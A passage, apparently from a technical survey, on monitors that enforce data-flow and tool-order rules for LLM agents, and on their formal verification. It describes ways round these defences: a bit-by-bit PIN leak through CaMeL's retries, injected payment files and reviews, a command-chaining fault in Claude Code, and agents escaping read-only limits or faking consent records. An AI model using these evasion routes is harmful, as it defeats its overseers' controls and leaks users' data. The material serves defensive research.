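A system can track implicit flows with a program-counter label, which covers all the data that determined which step the program has reached. *SPA* (2026), which describes a defence that plans first, joins this label with those of a step's inputs:

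label(step) = program-counter label ⊔ label(input 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(input n)

In the calendar program, the condition `if clash` depends on the appointment, so every step inside it has the label {user}. The monitor would therefore block the email to Bob regardless of its contents. The agent could never message anyone else because of a private appointment, although sending such messages is its job.

Costa and colleagues therefore chose a weaker guarantee for FIDES, called explicit secrecy. It requires that the sequence of steps the agent took would have the same public effects if run on different private data, which means the agent has not copied any secret into a public place. The guarantee does not cover what an observer can infer from the sequence itself. This is reasonable for the calendar agent, since the user presumably accepts that Bob will guess there was a conflict. It would be less suitable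 for a lawyer's calendar if moving one meeting revealed that a merger was under way.

CaMeL tracks implicit flows, but Garby and colleagues found ways around its tracking. CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program changes the variable, so a program can leak a secret by skipping a change. CaMeL also retries after an error, and the retry loop runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit, and fourteen attempts would be enough to reveal a four-digit PIN.

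In the LLMbda calculus, the interpreter halts any program that tries to change a public conversation because of a secret. An observer who notices the halt can still learn one bit, but the program cannot repeat this leak freely. The calculus's non-interference theorem also covers code that a model writes during the run. A further proof shows that the theorem applies to the interpreter that calls the model, not only to an idealised version. CaMeL has no comparable proof, and FIDES has one only for a fixed kind of agent loop.

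### Declassification and endorsement

Useful agents sometimes have to relax a label. Declassification lets more readers see private data. For instance, when the user agrees to three o'clock, the system can change the label of that time from {user} to {user, Bob}. The change should apply only to the time, because relabeling everything in the context would also let Bob see the appointment's title.

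An attacker might trick an agent into declassifying private data. A rule called robust declassification prevents this by allowing private data to go to new readers only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. Costa and colleagues show that a monitor enforces this rule if it checks integrity but not readers. This stops attackers from stealing data through injected instructions, but it does not stop mistakes. If the calendar contains only events that the user typed in, the whole context is trusted and the monitor allows the careless email to Bob, so SPEC1 needs the check on readers.

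Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, marks untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming emails into a few fixed categories and uses the category in its reply. The category is untrusted because it comes from a stranger's email, but the program can safely endorse it after checking that it is on the list. A hostile sender can then affect which category the agent picks, but cannot add any text.

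Endorsing free text is much riskier. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues tested on the banking tasks, is allowed to include endorsements in the programs it writes. It first tests each program on made-up data, so that error messages from real, untrusted data never influence the code. With GPT-5.2 and all its checks on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, so the comparison favours Randori. With two other models, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26 when endorsement was removed.

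Both successful attacks on Randori exploited an endorsement. The user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When Garby and colleagues removed endorsement, the system blocked the attack, but it also refused genuine payment files. No label can distinguish genuine files from altered ones, because the user asked the agent to follow the file's instructions in both cases.

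Garby and colleagues also proved that an endorsement cannot weaken confidentiality, even if an attacker chooses the untrusted data and the program endorses it carelessly. The proof keeps the two parts of a label separate, so a program can give up some control over what influences the agent without giving up control over who learns what.

### Rules on individual records

A set of readers only roughly describes where data came from. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again, and an advertisement in an email contains an instruction to buy diet pills too. The two purchases look alike, but the shirt's product number comes from the user's order history and the pills' product number comes from the email.

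Summers, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Steering*, write rules directly about where data comes from. Their system stores the user's request, the tool calls and the tool results as tables in a database. Before a call runs, the system treats it as a new row in a table and checks the rules for that table. One rule might require that a product number in the shopping cart match the shirt in the order history. Another might allow a social security number in an answer only if it belongs to the patient the user asked about.

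If a call breaks a rule, the system returns an explanation and lists the tables the values should come from. The model then has to rewrite the call as a database query. This solves part of the labelling problem, because a query specifies where each value comes from, whereas a normal tool call contains only the value.

The explanation made a large difference on AgentDyn, a benchmark with harder tasks than AgentDojo. Compared with no defence, stopping an agent that used Qwen3 235B after a violation lowered its task completion rate by 36 percentage points, and returning a generic warning lowered it by about 10. Returning the specific explanation raised the rate by 6.5 points, to 61%, and no attacks succeeded. The other nine defences tested, including CaMeL, either let many attacks through or caused agents to complete far fewer tasks. Across four benchmarks and up to five models, the system reduced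 the average rate of successful attacks from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

These results depend partly on language models as well as deterministic rules. In AgentDyn, the attacker's text and the information needed for the task can be in the same document, so a rule based on where data came from cannot separate them. Summers and colleagues added a language model that checks such text for instructions, and the score of zero on AgentDyn depends partly on this check. A model also wrote most of the rules, separately for each task, and some were too strict. With the model Kimi K2.5 on AgentDojo, the rules stopped all attacks but also blocked safe actions, and the agent completed fewer tasks than it did without them.

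### A shell that can run anything

Each of the calendar agent's tools does one thing, so a monitor can tell in advance what a call will affect. But a shell, the command line through which coding agents do most of their work, can run any program. The text of a command may not show which files the program will read or where it will send them.

Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, watch the command as it runs instead of trying to predict its effects. Flowsh puts each command in a sandbox, where it can reach files and the network only through channels that Flowsh monitors. It records every file the command opens and every server it contacts, and computes one label for the whole command:

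label(command) = label(agent's context) ⊔ labels of variables in the command ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

The program can change files as it runs, but Flowsh keeps the changes in a temporary layer. When the command ends, Flowsh checks the label and applies the changes, discards them or asks the user. Flowsh cannot undo a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It checks even requests that only read a web page, because the page's address can contain data. Kim and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's agents had permission only to read the web but wrote to a public wiki and communicated with other agents there.

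Labels also have to stay with data when it is stored. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent with one tool that sends private messages and another that returns sent messages as public data. The agent could remove a label by sending a message to its own user and reading it back. Flowsh stores a label with each file, so a later command that reads the file inherits the label's restrictions, even in a new session.

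Using a single label for a whole command brings back over-tainting on a smaller scale. If a program opens a private file without using it, everything the program writes is labeled private. This includes files it wrote before opening the private one, because Flowsh ignores the order in which a program opens and writes files.

Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, using GPT-6.2 Sol. They counted how often each would ask for approval if it had to ask about every action it could not guarantee was safe. On 17 office and programming tasks, Flowsh asked 1.2 times per completed task and the sandbox asked 6.7 times, but Flowsh completed 88% of runs and the sandbox completed 96%. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Flowsh asked 0.4 times and completed 68%, while the sandbox asked 9.7 times and completed 78%. Some of Flowsh's failures occurred because it ends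 every process when a command finishes, so an agent cannot leave a server running. These results assume an approver who refuses every action that an attacker caused and no others.

They also ran the tasks with nobody to approve actions, and assumed that an attacker controlled everything the model wrote after it read malicious text. None of 40 attacks succeeded against Flowsh, while all 51 succeeded against the permissive sandbox. This is stronger evidence than most AgentDojo results because it does not depend on the model resisting the attack.

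Without an approver, Flowsh completed 59% of the office and programming runs, but the result depended heavily on the data involved:

| Data the task requires | Runs completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 |
| Untrusted and private | 6 of 27 |

Over-tainting is therefore a serious problem mainly when an agent has to combine private data with text from strangers, as email assistants usually do.

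In these tests, Flowsh got its perfect score for trusted and private data under a policy that still permits some leaks. The policy, robust declassification, allowed a network request if the command's label was trusted or if the recipient was a permitted reader, so it would not have stopped an agent from carelessly telling Bob about an appointment in a trusted calendar. Kim and colleagues point out that developers can remove the exception for trusted data, but then even harmless tasks may need more approvals.

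### What flow rules leave untouched

Information can leak through channels that carry no labels, such as timing and the size of network messages, which Costa and colleagues exclude from their model. For example, if an agent takes longer to answer when the calendar contains many private events, someone who measures the delay learns something about the calendar.

Flow rules also do not stop an agent from passing false text to someone who is permitted to read it. Suppose a user asks FIDES to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager. A hostile email could make the quarantined model produce an empty or misleading summary, and FIDES would deliver it, because the manager is a permitted reader and the email did not influence the choice of recipient. A stricter policy could require the summary to be trusted, but then the agent could not send anyone a summary of outside email. In AgentDojo's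 travel tasks, a hotel review can carry the attacker's message, and an agent that quotes the review passes that message to the user. Garby and colleagues report that one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's own evaluation was of this kind.

Finally, an agent can do the wrong thing with data it is allowed to use. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted transaction descriptions from the planner, which judged from the amounts alone that one transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The decision was little better than a guess, but it broke no label-based rule, and the benchmark counted it as a success.

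SPEC1 would also allow the calendar agent to move the wrong meeting and tell nobody, because an unsent email cannot disclose anything.

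## Rules on the order of tool calls

SPEC2 requires the calendar agent to email every attendee immediately after it updates an event. Data labels cannot express this requirement, because the agent violates it by omitting a call or making one at the wrong point in the sequence. Computer scientists usually use temporal logic to write rules about order.

### Three rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators to ordinary logic so that a formula can refer to earlier and later steps of a trace. Four are enough here:

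| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ A | A holds at every step |
| ◇ A | A holds now or at some later step |
| ◆ A | A held at some earlier step |
| ○ A | A holds at the next step |

The symbol ¬ means "not", and → means "implies". A customer-service agent that must authenticate the customer before using any other tool has to satisfy this formula:

□ (other_tool → ◆ authenticate)

Doshi and colleagues mention a blunt way to keep private event details out of the calendar agent's emails, which is to forbid `send_email` after `list_events`:

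□ (send_email → ¬ ◆ list_events)

For an event with Bob as its only attendee, SPEC2 becomes:

□ (update_event → ○ send_email(Bob))

If Cara attends too, the agent may email them in either order, and the formula has to list both:

□ (update_event → (○ send_email(Bob) ∧ ○○ send_email(Cara)) ∨ (○ send_email(Cara) ∧ ○○ send_email(Bob)))

Written this way, an event with eight attendees needs 40,320 alternatives.

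The authentication formula also has a loophole, because a failed login satisfies it, and so does a successful login by a different customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter version for an online shop. The agent may look up an order only after it has found the customer's account by email address, and only if the order belongs to that account.

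### Running a rule as an automaton

A monitor can enforce such a rule with an automaton, a machine that has one current state and updates it after each call. For SPEC2, the state is the set of people the agent still has to email. Eight attendees give only 256 possible sets, because the state doesn't include the order of the emails already sent.

When the set is empty, the agent may call any tool. A successful `update_event` puts the event's attendees into the set. From then on, the monitor allows only an email to someone in the set, and it removes that person once the email has gone. Suppose the agent moves a budget review that Bob and Cara attend:

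| Proposed call | Still to email | Decision | Still to email afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Nobody | Allow | Nobody |
| `update_event` for the budget review | Nobody | Allow | Bob, Cara |
| `send_email` to Bob | Bob, Cara | Allow | Cara |
| `update_event` for another meeting | Cara | Block | Cara |
| `send_email` to Bob again | Cara | Block | Cara |
| `send_email` to Cara | Cara | Allow | Nobody |

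Because of the word "directly", the agent can't even reread the calendar to check the new time before it emails Cara. A developer could exempt calls that only read data without defeating the rule's purpose. The rule also needs a way to release the agent from the duty to email Cara, because if her address no longer exists, every email to her fails and the agent can do nothing else. The monitor could then ask the user to waive the duty.

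### The half that blocking cannot enforce

Suppose the agent stops after it has emailed Bob. The set still contains Cara, but there is no tool call for the monitor to block. SPEC2 combines a safety property, "nothing else happens until the emails are sent", with a liveness property, "the emails are sent". The theorem on safety properties implies that blocking can enforce only the safety property.

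In temporal logic, the weak and strong readings of ○ ("next") differ at the end of a trace. Under the weak reading, ○ A holds if there is no next step, so an agent that updates an event and stops has complied. The same agent has broken the rule under the strong reading, which requires a next step in which A holds.

Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues' system, allows a call if at least one continuation of the trace would satisfy the rules. A rule that requires an email at some later point therefore never blocks a call, because the agent could still send the email afterward. If the agent tries to finish without sending it, Agent-C ends the run with an error marker. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that also checks for unmet requirements when the run ends. Both systems can report that Cara never got an email, but by then the meeting has moved. A monitor could also remind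 the agent and let it continue, though the model might not act on the reminder.

A firmer remedy is to replace `update_event` with a single tool that changes the event and emails everyone. The agent then cannot update the event and stop before emailing. If the tool writes a standard message, the agent cannot explain or negotiate. If the agent supplies the text, the monitor still has to check it against SPEC1. The mail server may also fail after the calendar has accepted the change. The tool then has to keep trying to send the emails, since it can restore the old time but cannot recall emails already sent.

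Alternatively, the monitor can send the missing emails itself. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a rule language that allows this. A rule for the calendar agent might look like this:

```
rule @notify_attendees
trigger agent_finish
check attendees_not_notified
enforce invoke_action(send_standard_notice)
end
```

This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns monitors that only respond to proposed calls. But the monitor now needs its own access to the mail service, and its notice can contain only what a template provides. The trigger fires only when the agent finishes, so if the agent crashes, some other process has to detect that Cara is still waiting.

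The last option is to hold back the calendar update until the agent has written the emails, as an edit automaton would. If the emails went out while the update waited, Bob might hear about a new time that the calendar then rejected. It would be safer to keep the emails as drafts and release them together with the update. If the agent then stops early, nothing changes and the rule holds, but the meeting stays at noon although the user agreed to move it. The agent also cannot react to the calendar rejecting three o'clock while the update is held back.

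The combined tool looks like the best choice for the calendar agent, because attendees usually need only a standard notice of the new time. An agent that has to negotiate needs to write free text. It can use drafts for this, but only until it has to wait for a reply.

### Using order in place of data flow

The ban on `send_email` after `list_events` is an ordering rule that does the work of a flow rule. It requires no labels, only the names of two tools. Its verdicts can differ from SPEC1's in both directions:

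| | Harmless email | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| How the run starts | The user asks the agent to resolve a conflict | The calendar software starts the agent by passing it the new event, "STD treatment appointment" |
| Calls before the email | `list_events` returns two work meetings that Bob attends, and `update_event` moves one | None |
| Email to Bob | Gives the new time | Explains that the user is busy at noon because of the appointment |
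| Ordering rule | Blocks | Allows |
| SPEC1 | Allows | Blocks |

The ordering rule blocks the harmless email because it doesn't depend on what `list_events` returned or who may read it. It allows the leak because the private title reached the agent by a route that the rule doesn't cover. If a developer added the other routes one by one, the result would resemble a flow rule that gives the agent's whole context a single label and treats every recipient as a stranger.

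A simple rule that forbids one action after another has occurred is still a good choice for an agent that never needs both. For example, an agent that reads a calendar and reports only to its user has no reason to send email, so the ban doesn't interfere with its work. Data-flow rules track where data came from, so they can't replace requirements to authenticate or notify, which depend on what the agent has done.

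### Four systems and their rule languages

An AgentSpec rule names a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, a rule can make the system ask the user before a bank transfer if the recipient is not a family member. The language has no temporal operators, but the condition is a function that receives the trace so far, so a developer can code an ordering requirement in it. Most published examples concern the current action.

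Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a simulated household robot, using ten kinds of dangerous task, such as pouring water onto a laptop. AgentSpec's rules reduced the share of dangerous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79% in a category to zero. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. They wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that the rules work on dangers somebody has already identified. Rules written by the model OpenAI o1 caught about 71% of the dangerous robot tasks.

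Agent-C has operators for order, including `Before`, `After` and `Seq`. `Seq` requires two calls to occur in a given order. Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logic and has a solver check each call while the model is writing it. If a call breaks a rule, Agent-C can have an open-weight model rewrite just the offending part, but it has to request a new call from a closed model. The language has no operator for "next", so it cannot express "directly" in SPEC2, though Kamath and colleagues note that they could add one.

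Agent-C was tested on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. On the shop's ordinary tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93% of runs without Agent-C and in all runs with it, and its success rate rose from 76.5% to 80.5%. The success rate of the smaller model Qwen3-32B rose far more on the same tasks, from 25.5% to 53.3%. Part of these gains arose because a run counted as a success only if it also followed the policy. In 17 separate scripted attempts to make the agent break the shop's policy, Claude completed the harmful task in 5 without Agent-C and in none with it. Across the shop and airline tests, Agent-C increased Qwen3-32B's average time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

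The design should produce perfect compliance, but that compliance is only as meaningful as the events in the trace. To enforce rules that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added an `action_confirmed` tool that records the consent. If the model calls this tool without asking the customer, the trace still satisfies the rule.

VIGIL enforces the written instructions that come with packaged agent skills. A language model translates the instructions into rules, and a solver then checks the trace against them. The language has six forms:

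| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Absence | A never happens |
| Precedence | A happens only after B |
| Response | B follows every A |
| Bounded response | B follows every A within a fixed number of calls |
| Resolve | B settles the last A by the end of the run |
| Until | After A, C may not happen until B does |

"Until" can express the half of SPEC2 that blocking can enforce, and "response" can express the duty to send the emails.

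Li and colleagues compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which broke a rule. One alternative, Progent, turns a policy into a list of permitted calls.

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of violation. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the problem, VIGIL found 298 of 300 violations, the language model 297 and AgentSpec 290. All three raised similar numbers of false alarms.

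In the 152 runs, VIGIL missed a script that wrote an archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, because the trace contained only the call that started the script. One false alarm came from a rule about bulk changes to a calendar. The language model had dropped the word "bulk" when translating the rule, so VIGIL flagged an agent for moving a single event.

The fourth system, FORGE (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, 2026), first appeared as PCAS, short for Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) reports that PCAS raised compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models. The system's rules are written in Datalog, a database query language, and they query a graph that links each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it. One rule lets a coding agent publish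 code only after security scans have covered every recent edit. A rule that only required a scan before publishing would accept a scan from before the last edit.

When FORGE blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then correct its mistake. On airline tasks in τ²-bench, the average success rate across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse.

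Palumbo and colleagues also used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. One was the flow policy from FIDES, which forbids consequential calls once untrusted data has entered the context. The other checks whether the user asked for an action's effect and whether the action's target comes from an acceptable source. Under both policies, the agent used GPT-4o and received the user's request again after each batch of tool results.

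| Policy | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Policy on each action's origin | 62.5% | 0.9% |

Checking the history of each action recovered more than half of the tasks lost under the flow policy, with almost the same protection. This requires a more detailed policy, since someone has to decide which sources are acceptable for which actions.

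### Rules that count or remember data

An automaton with a fixed number of states can count only to a fixed number. The rule "at most three retries" needs four states, and leaving it out can be expensive. Li and colleagues found that NVIDIA's instructions for running jobs on a computing cluster set no limit on retries, and an agent kept resubmitting jobs after failures. NVIDIA acknowledged that the cost was a real concern. To track a total per customer or per recipient, the monitor needs a separate counter for each, as in Ray's spending gate. FORGE has no built-in support for time, so anyone writing an hourly limit has to handle the timestamps by hand.

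Many ordering rules also have to connect two calls through a shared value. Li and colleagues describe software for a self-driving car in which an agent estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to find moving objects. The instructions require the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but in one run it validated only the final result. A rule that required only some validation between the estimate and the end of the run would have accepted this. VIGIL's rule contains a variable x and requires that the same x used in the later step was validated earlier. When Li and colleagues removed VIGIL's ability to read the arguments inside commands, the share of violations it found fell from 95.8% to 63.9%.

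SPEC2 also depends on data, because the monitor has to look up the attendees. If an update removes Cara from the event, she most needs to know, but the new guest list omits her. The monitor should therefore combine the guest lists from before and after the update.

### Parallel calls, retries and delegated agents

The automaton is designed for calls that arrive one at a time, each with a known result, but many models can request several calls at once. If the calendar agent requests the update and both emails together, an email may leave before the calendar rejects the new time. The monitor can put the calls in sequence and wait for each result, but this slows the agent.

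When several agents work at the same time, their events may have no single meaningful order. FORGE therefore uses a partial order, in which one event comes before another only if it could have influenced it. Before deciding on a call, FORGE's monitor waits until its graph of events includes everything that led to the call. The graph may still be incomplete if a tool starts background tasks that FORGE does not track. "Directly followed" also has no clear meaning in a partial order, since another agent's unrelated search may fall between an update and the emails about it. A more workable version of SPEC2 would apply to each calendar event separately. After one agent moves a calendar event, no agent may move it again until its attendees have been told.

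Zhou and Zhang point out that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. Suppose the mail service times out while the agent is emailing Cara. If the monitor counts the email as sent, Cara may never hear about the change. If it counts the email as unsent, she may get two, although SPEC2 requires one. The usual remedy is to give each notification a unique identifier so that the mail service can discard duplicates. If the service doesn't support this, sending a second email does less harm than risking that Cara gets none.

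Delegation raises the question of whether one agent's permission covers another. Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on a system in which five agents look for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent needed a supervisor's approval, valid only for that agent's current session, before it queried a government database of drug labels. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With FORGE they made none, because it blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents requested approval and tried again. These extra steps lengthened the average run from 59 to 67 seconds, but all 15 answers were still correct.

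Fresh approval does not help if the plan changes after the parent agent delegates a task. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can continue with the old plan. The calendar agent might move a meeting to three o'clock, ask a second agent to email Cara, and then move the meeting again, to four, at the user's request. If the second agent then sends its email, Cara gets the wrong time, even though the email followed an update, as the rule requires. To catch this, the monitor needs one trace covering both agents and a rule that the time in the email must match the latest successful update.

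## Enforcing the rules outside the model, and checking them before use

A data-flow or tool-sequence rule has no effect until a program applies it to the agent's tool calls. Doshi and colleagues want that program to be independent of the agent, but even an independent program can fail if some actions bypass it or its rules contradict each other.

### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard for such programs since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

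- Every protected action passes through it.
- The software it controls cannot alter it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If the calendar agent also had a command line, it could send mail without calling `send_email`, and the monitor would never check that mail. An agent can also tamper with the data a monitor relies on, without changing the monitor's code. SPEC1 lets the agent tell people about events they attend, so the monitor has to look up the guest list. If `update_event` can change that list, the agent can add Bob to the medical appointment and then tell him about it. The guest list therefore needs protection too, such as a rule that only the user may add guests.

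The monitor also has to act in time. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which describes a monitor for coding agents, distinguishes mediation from observation. A mediating monitor evaluates an operation before the operating system performs it, so a refused operation never takes effect. A monitor that only observes can raise an alarm about an email but cannot recall it after it has been sent. AgentBouncer mediates properly, but it combines fixed rules with a language model that judges whether an operation is necessary and safe, and nobody can analyse that model as completely as a short program.

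A similar weakness can arise earlier, in writing the rules. *Sapien* (2026) describes an engine that generates a policy from the user's prompt, turns it into an automaton and checks every tool call against that automaton. If the policy contains a mistake, the automaton enforces it as strictly as the correct rules.

### Effects that the call does not reveal

A monitor can intercept every call and still miss an action if the call does not show what the tool will do. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives two examples from permission rules that compare commands with text patterns. In March 2026, a fault in Claude Code let forbidden commands through when they followed a permitted one on the same line, because the program checked only the first command against its list. Even without that fault, a rule against opening a file does not stop an agent from opening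 it with a line of Python.

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a harder case, in which an agent runs three commands:

1. Upload `report.txt`, a harmless status report, to GitHub.
2. Copy a confidential list of the company's servers over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to GitHub.

The two uploads use the same command, but only the second leaks anything. To tell them apart, the monitor needs a record of what the copy did to the file.

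Tether, a system from Google DeepMind, holds back each command's file changes and network requests until it has checked them, much as Flowsh does. It records the command's system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system), translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks each action against the policy. The translation is conservative. For example, if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that the script copied data between them.

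On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks through databases, background services and other things Tether cannot trace in detail. Tether can only forbid all contact with these. It also depends on the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and the translation of system calls, which together are a large body of software. Sistla and colleagues proved properties of the policy checker but only tested the translation, by generating random sequences of file operations and comparing the results with the correct ones.

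*LEANGUARD* takes a simpler approach and refuses any call whose effects it cannot determine. In its tests under attack, 13% of the refused calls were refused for this reason, and many of these were shell commands. This policy is reasonable for a customer-service agent, but it would block most of a coding agent's work.

For the calendar agent, a monitor that applies SPEC1 only to `send_email` never checks the notices that the calendar service may send automatically. The developer should treat `update_event` as a tool that also sends mail, and check the new event details against everyone who will receive them.

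### Four tiers of rules

Doshi and colleagues sort specifications into four tiers by what the monitor should do. Each tier can contain data-flow rules and tool-sequence rules.

| Tier | What the monitor does | Rule for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses | Private data may not flow into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires | After each `update_event`, the agent must call `send_email` once for each attendee |
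| Allowlist | Permits without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user decides whether an email may include private information |

The tiers are meant to reserve the user's attention for decisions that could cause a loss. A developer can adjust them to the risk, for example by allowing emails that follow an approved template or by requiring confirmation only for recipients outside the company.

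The tiers overlap, and Doshi and colleagues do not give an order of precedence. The email telling Bob about the medical appointment is on the allowlist because it is the first email to him after an update, but it is also on the blocklist because it contains private data. If the monitor stopped at the first matching rule and read the allowlist first, it would send the email. The allowlist rule covers only whether an email is necessary, so the monitor still has to check the email's contents.

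The blocklist and the confirmation tier also cover the same flow. The blocklist forbids private data in an email, while the confirmation tier lets the user approve it. They are compatible if the user's approval declassifies the item for Bob, because the blocklist then no longer forbids emailing it to him.

### When the mustlist requires what the blocklist forbids

Suppose the agent has just moved the work meeting to three o'clock. The mustlist now requires an email to Bob before anything else. But SPEC1, taken literally, means the new time must be kept from Bob, so the blocklist blocks any email that mentions it. The agent can't notify Bob or do anything else, and Bob still expects to meet at noon.

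The rules conflict only if no permitted email would tell Bob the new time. If an email is refused because the agent's draft mentions the appointment, the agent can delete that sentence and try again.

The blocklist is the better default, because a late notice can still go out once the user approves it, but nobody can undo a disclosure. However, if a hospital's agent has to warn an emergency doctor about a patient's allergy, withholding the warning could do more harm than revealing the record. The choice depends on which loss is worse, so it belongs in the hazard analysis, not in the monitor's code.

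Avoiding the conflict is better still. Before the monitor allows `update_event`, it can check whether it would then permit a standard notice of the new time to every attendee. If not, it prompts the user to release the new time. The user is already approving three o'clock at that point, so this adds little work. The check also replaces a duty, which the monitor cannot enforce by blocking actions, with a condition that it can enforce by refusing the update until the condition holds.

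Existing policy languages mostly settle conflicts in favour of refusal. In Tether, one rule that refuses an action overrides any number of rules that allow it, and a company can impose a required policy that no team's own rules can loosen. Sistla and colleagues proved both properties in Lean, and also that the order of the rules makes no difference. LEANGUARD allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds and no rule forbids it. Neither language has a mustlist. A "requirement" in these systems is a condition on a call the agent proposes and cannot oblige the agent to make one, so the conflict over Bob's email cannot arise in them.

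Developers who need a mustlist can check before deployment whether it conflicts with the blocklist. A program can search for situations in which the agent must still email someone but the blocklist blocks every email that would inform that person. With three tools and a few attendees, the program can check every combination of labels and outstanding emails.

### The Alloy model

Doshi and colleagues checked their design with Alloy but did not build a monitor. Alloy is a language for describing a system in logic, with an analyser that searches for examples and counterexamples.

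Their model contains the steps of a run, the tools and the messages between them. Each message has labels for confidentiality and integrity. It also describes what each tool needs and what it may receive. For instance, `send_email` needs an address, a title and content, and must not receive unrelated private information unless someone has declassified it.

A predicate is a condition that is true or false of a given run. The model's predicate for the calendar leak, `private_leak`, is true if private data reaches a tool that is not authorised to receive it. In simplified form, it might look like this:

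```
pred private_leak {
  some s: Step, d: s.inputs |
    d.confidentiality = Private and
    s.tool not in d.authorised_tools
}
```

The predicate is true when some step s has a private input d that the tool used at that step is not authorised to receive. The analyser searches every combination of steps, tools and messages up to a fixed size for a run that makes the predicate true and obeys the rest of the model.

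Without any policies, the analyser quickly found such runs, including one in which private data went out in an external email. Doshi and colleagues then added policies and two steps that can make a flow acceptable, `UserConfirmation` and `Declassify`. For example, a policy might require confirmation before data goes to an untrusted tool. With these additions, the analyser found no leak.

The analyser still found harmless runs, such as one in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants. This matters because a policy could also prevent every leak by blocking every call. But it shows only that the agent can sometimes finish its work. To rule out the conflict over Bob's email, the analyser would have to show that a permitted notice exists after every possible update.

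### What the search leaves open

A bounded search can miss violations that take more steps than the bound allows. Suppose an agent may send a supplier at most $500 and each transfer is $100. A search of runs with up to five transfers finds no violation even if nothing enforces the limit, because exceeding $500 takes six transfers. Alloy's users accept this risk because most design errors show up in small examples. The calendar leak plausibly would, since it needs only two calls, one to read the appointment and one to send the email.

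One form of the check that Sistla and colleagues provide uses induction to remove the bound. The developer proves that any action the policy allows in a safe state leads to another safe state. If the agent starts in a safe state, then no sequence of allowed actions, of any length, can reach an unsafe state.

Neither method shows that the real tools behave like the model. If `update_event` only changes the calendar in the model, but the real service also sends a notice, the analyser will never find a leak through that notice. A supplier can also change a tool after the analysis.

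The model's treatment of users is more doubtful, because it counts a flow as acceptable once the `UserConfirmation` step has occurred. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so a user might well approve the email to Bob without reading it. The analyser would count that run as safe even though Bob had learned about the appointment.

In April 2026, Hong and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, built and released rule-based guardrails for the agents in three benchmarks. This work came closest to the planned policy engine, but the guardrails are checks for particular agents, not a general engine that takes labels and specifications as input.

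### A monitor with a proof

*LEANGUARD* provides a working monitor and proves that it allows a call only if the call satisfies the policy's formal meaning in temporal logic. The proof covers any policy and any history of events, however long. It guarantees that an agent cannot cause a change the policy forbids, as long as the facts the monitor receives match the real state of the system and every consequential call passes through the monitor.

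Two details of the design make these conditions easier to meet. The monitor refuses a call if a fact needed to check it is missing. Without this, a rule such as "the order has not shipped" might count as satisfied just because the order's status is unavailable. The monitor also records each call before the tool runs, so if a payment times out, the agent cannot repeat it while the outcome is unknown.

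Each user approval is recorded for one action, its exact arguments and the current state of the data, and the agent can use it only once. Approving one email to Bob therefore doesn't approve a different one. However, the record doesn't ensure that the user read the email, and the proof doesn't cover the step that turns a conversation into an approval record. In the customer-service tests, a language model replaced the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded approvals incorrectly.

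Those tests used τ²-bench with five fairly small Qwen models. At least 33 calls that the policy forbids took effect in 1,390 runs without the monitor, and none did with it, as the theorem implies. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor, 68.9% with plain refusals, and 70.9% when each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between 72.7% and 70.9% could be chance.

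The other benchmark, DTap, consists of attacks on agents in fields such as travel, medicine and finance:

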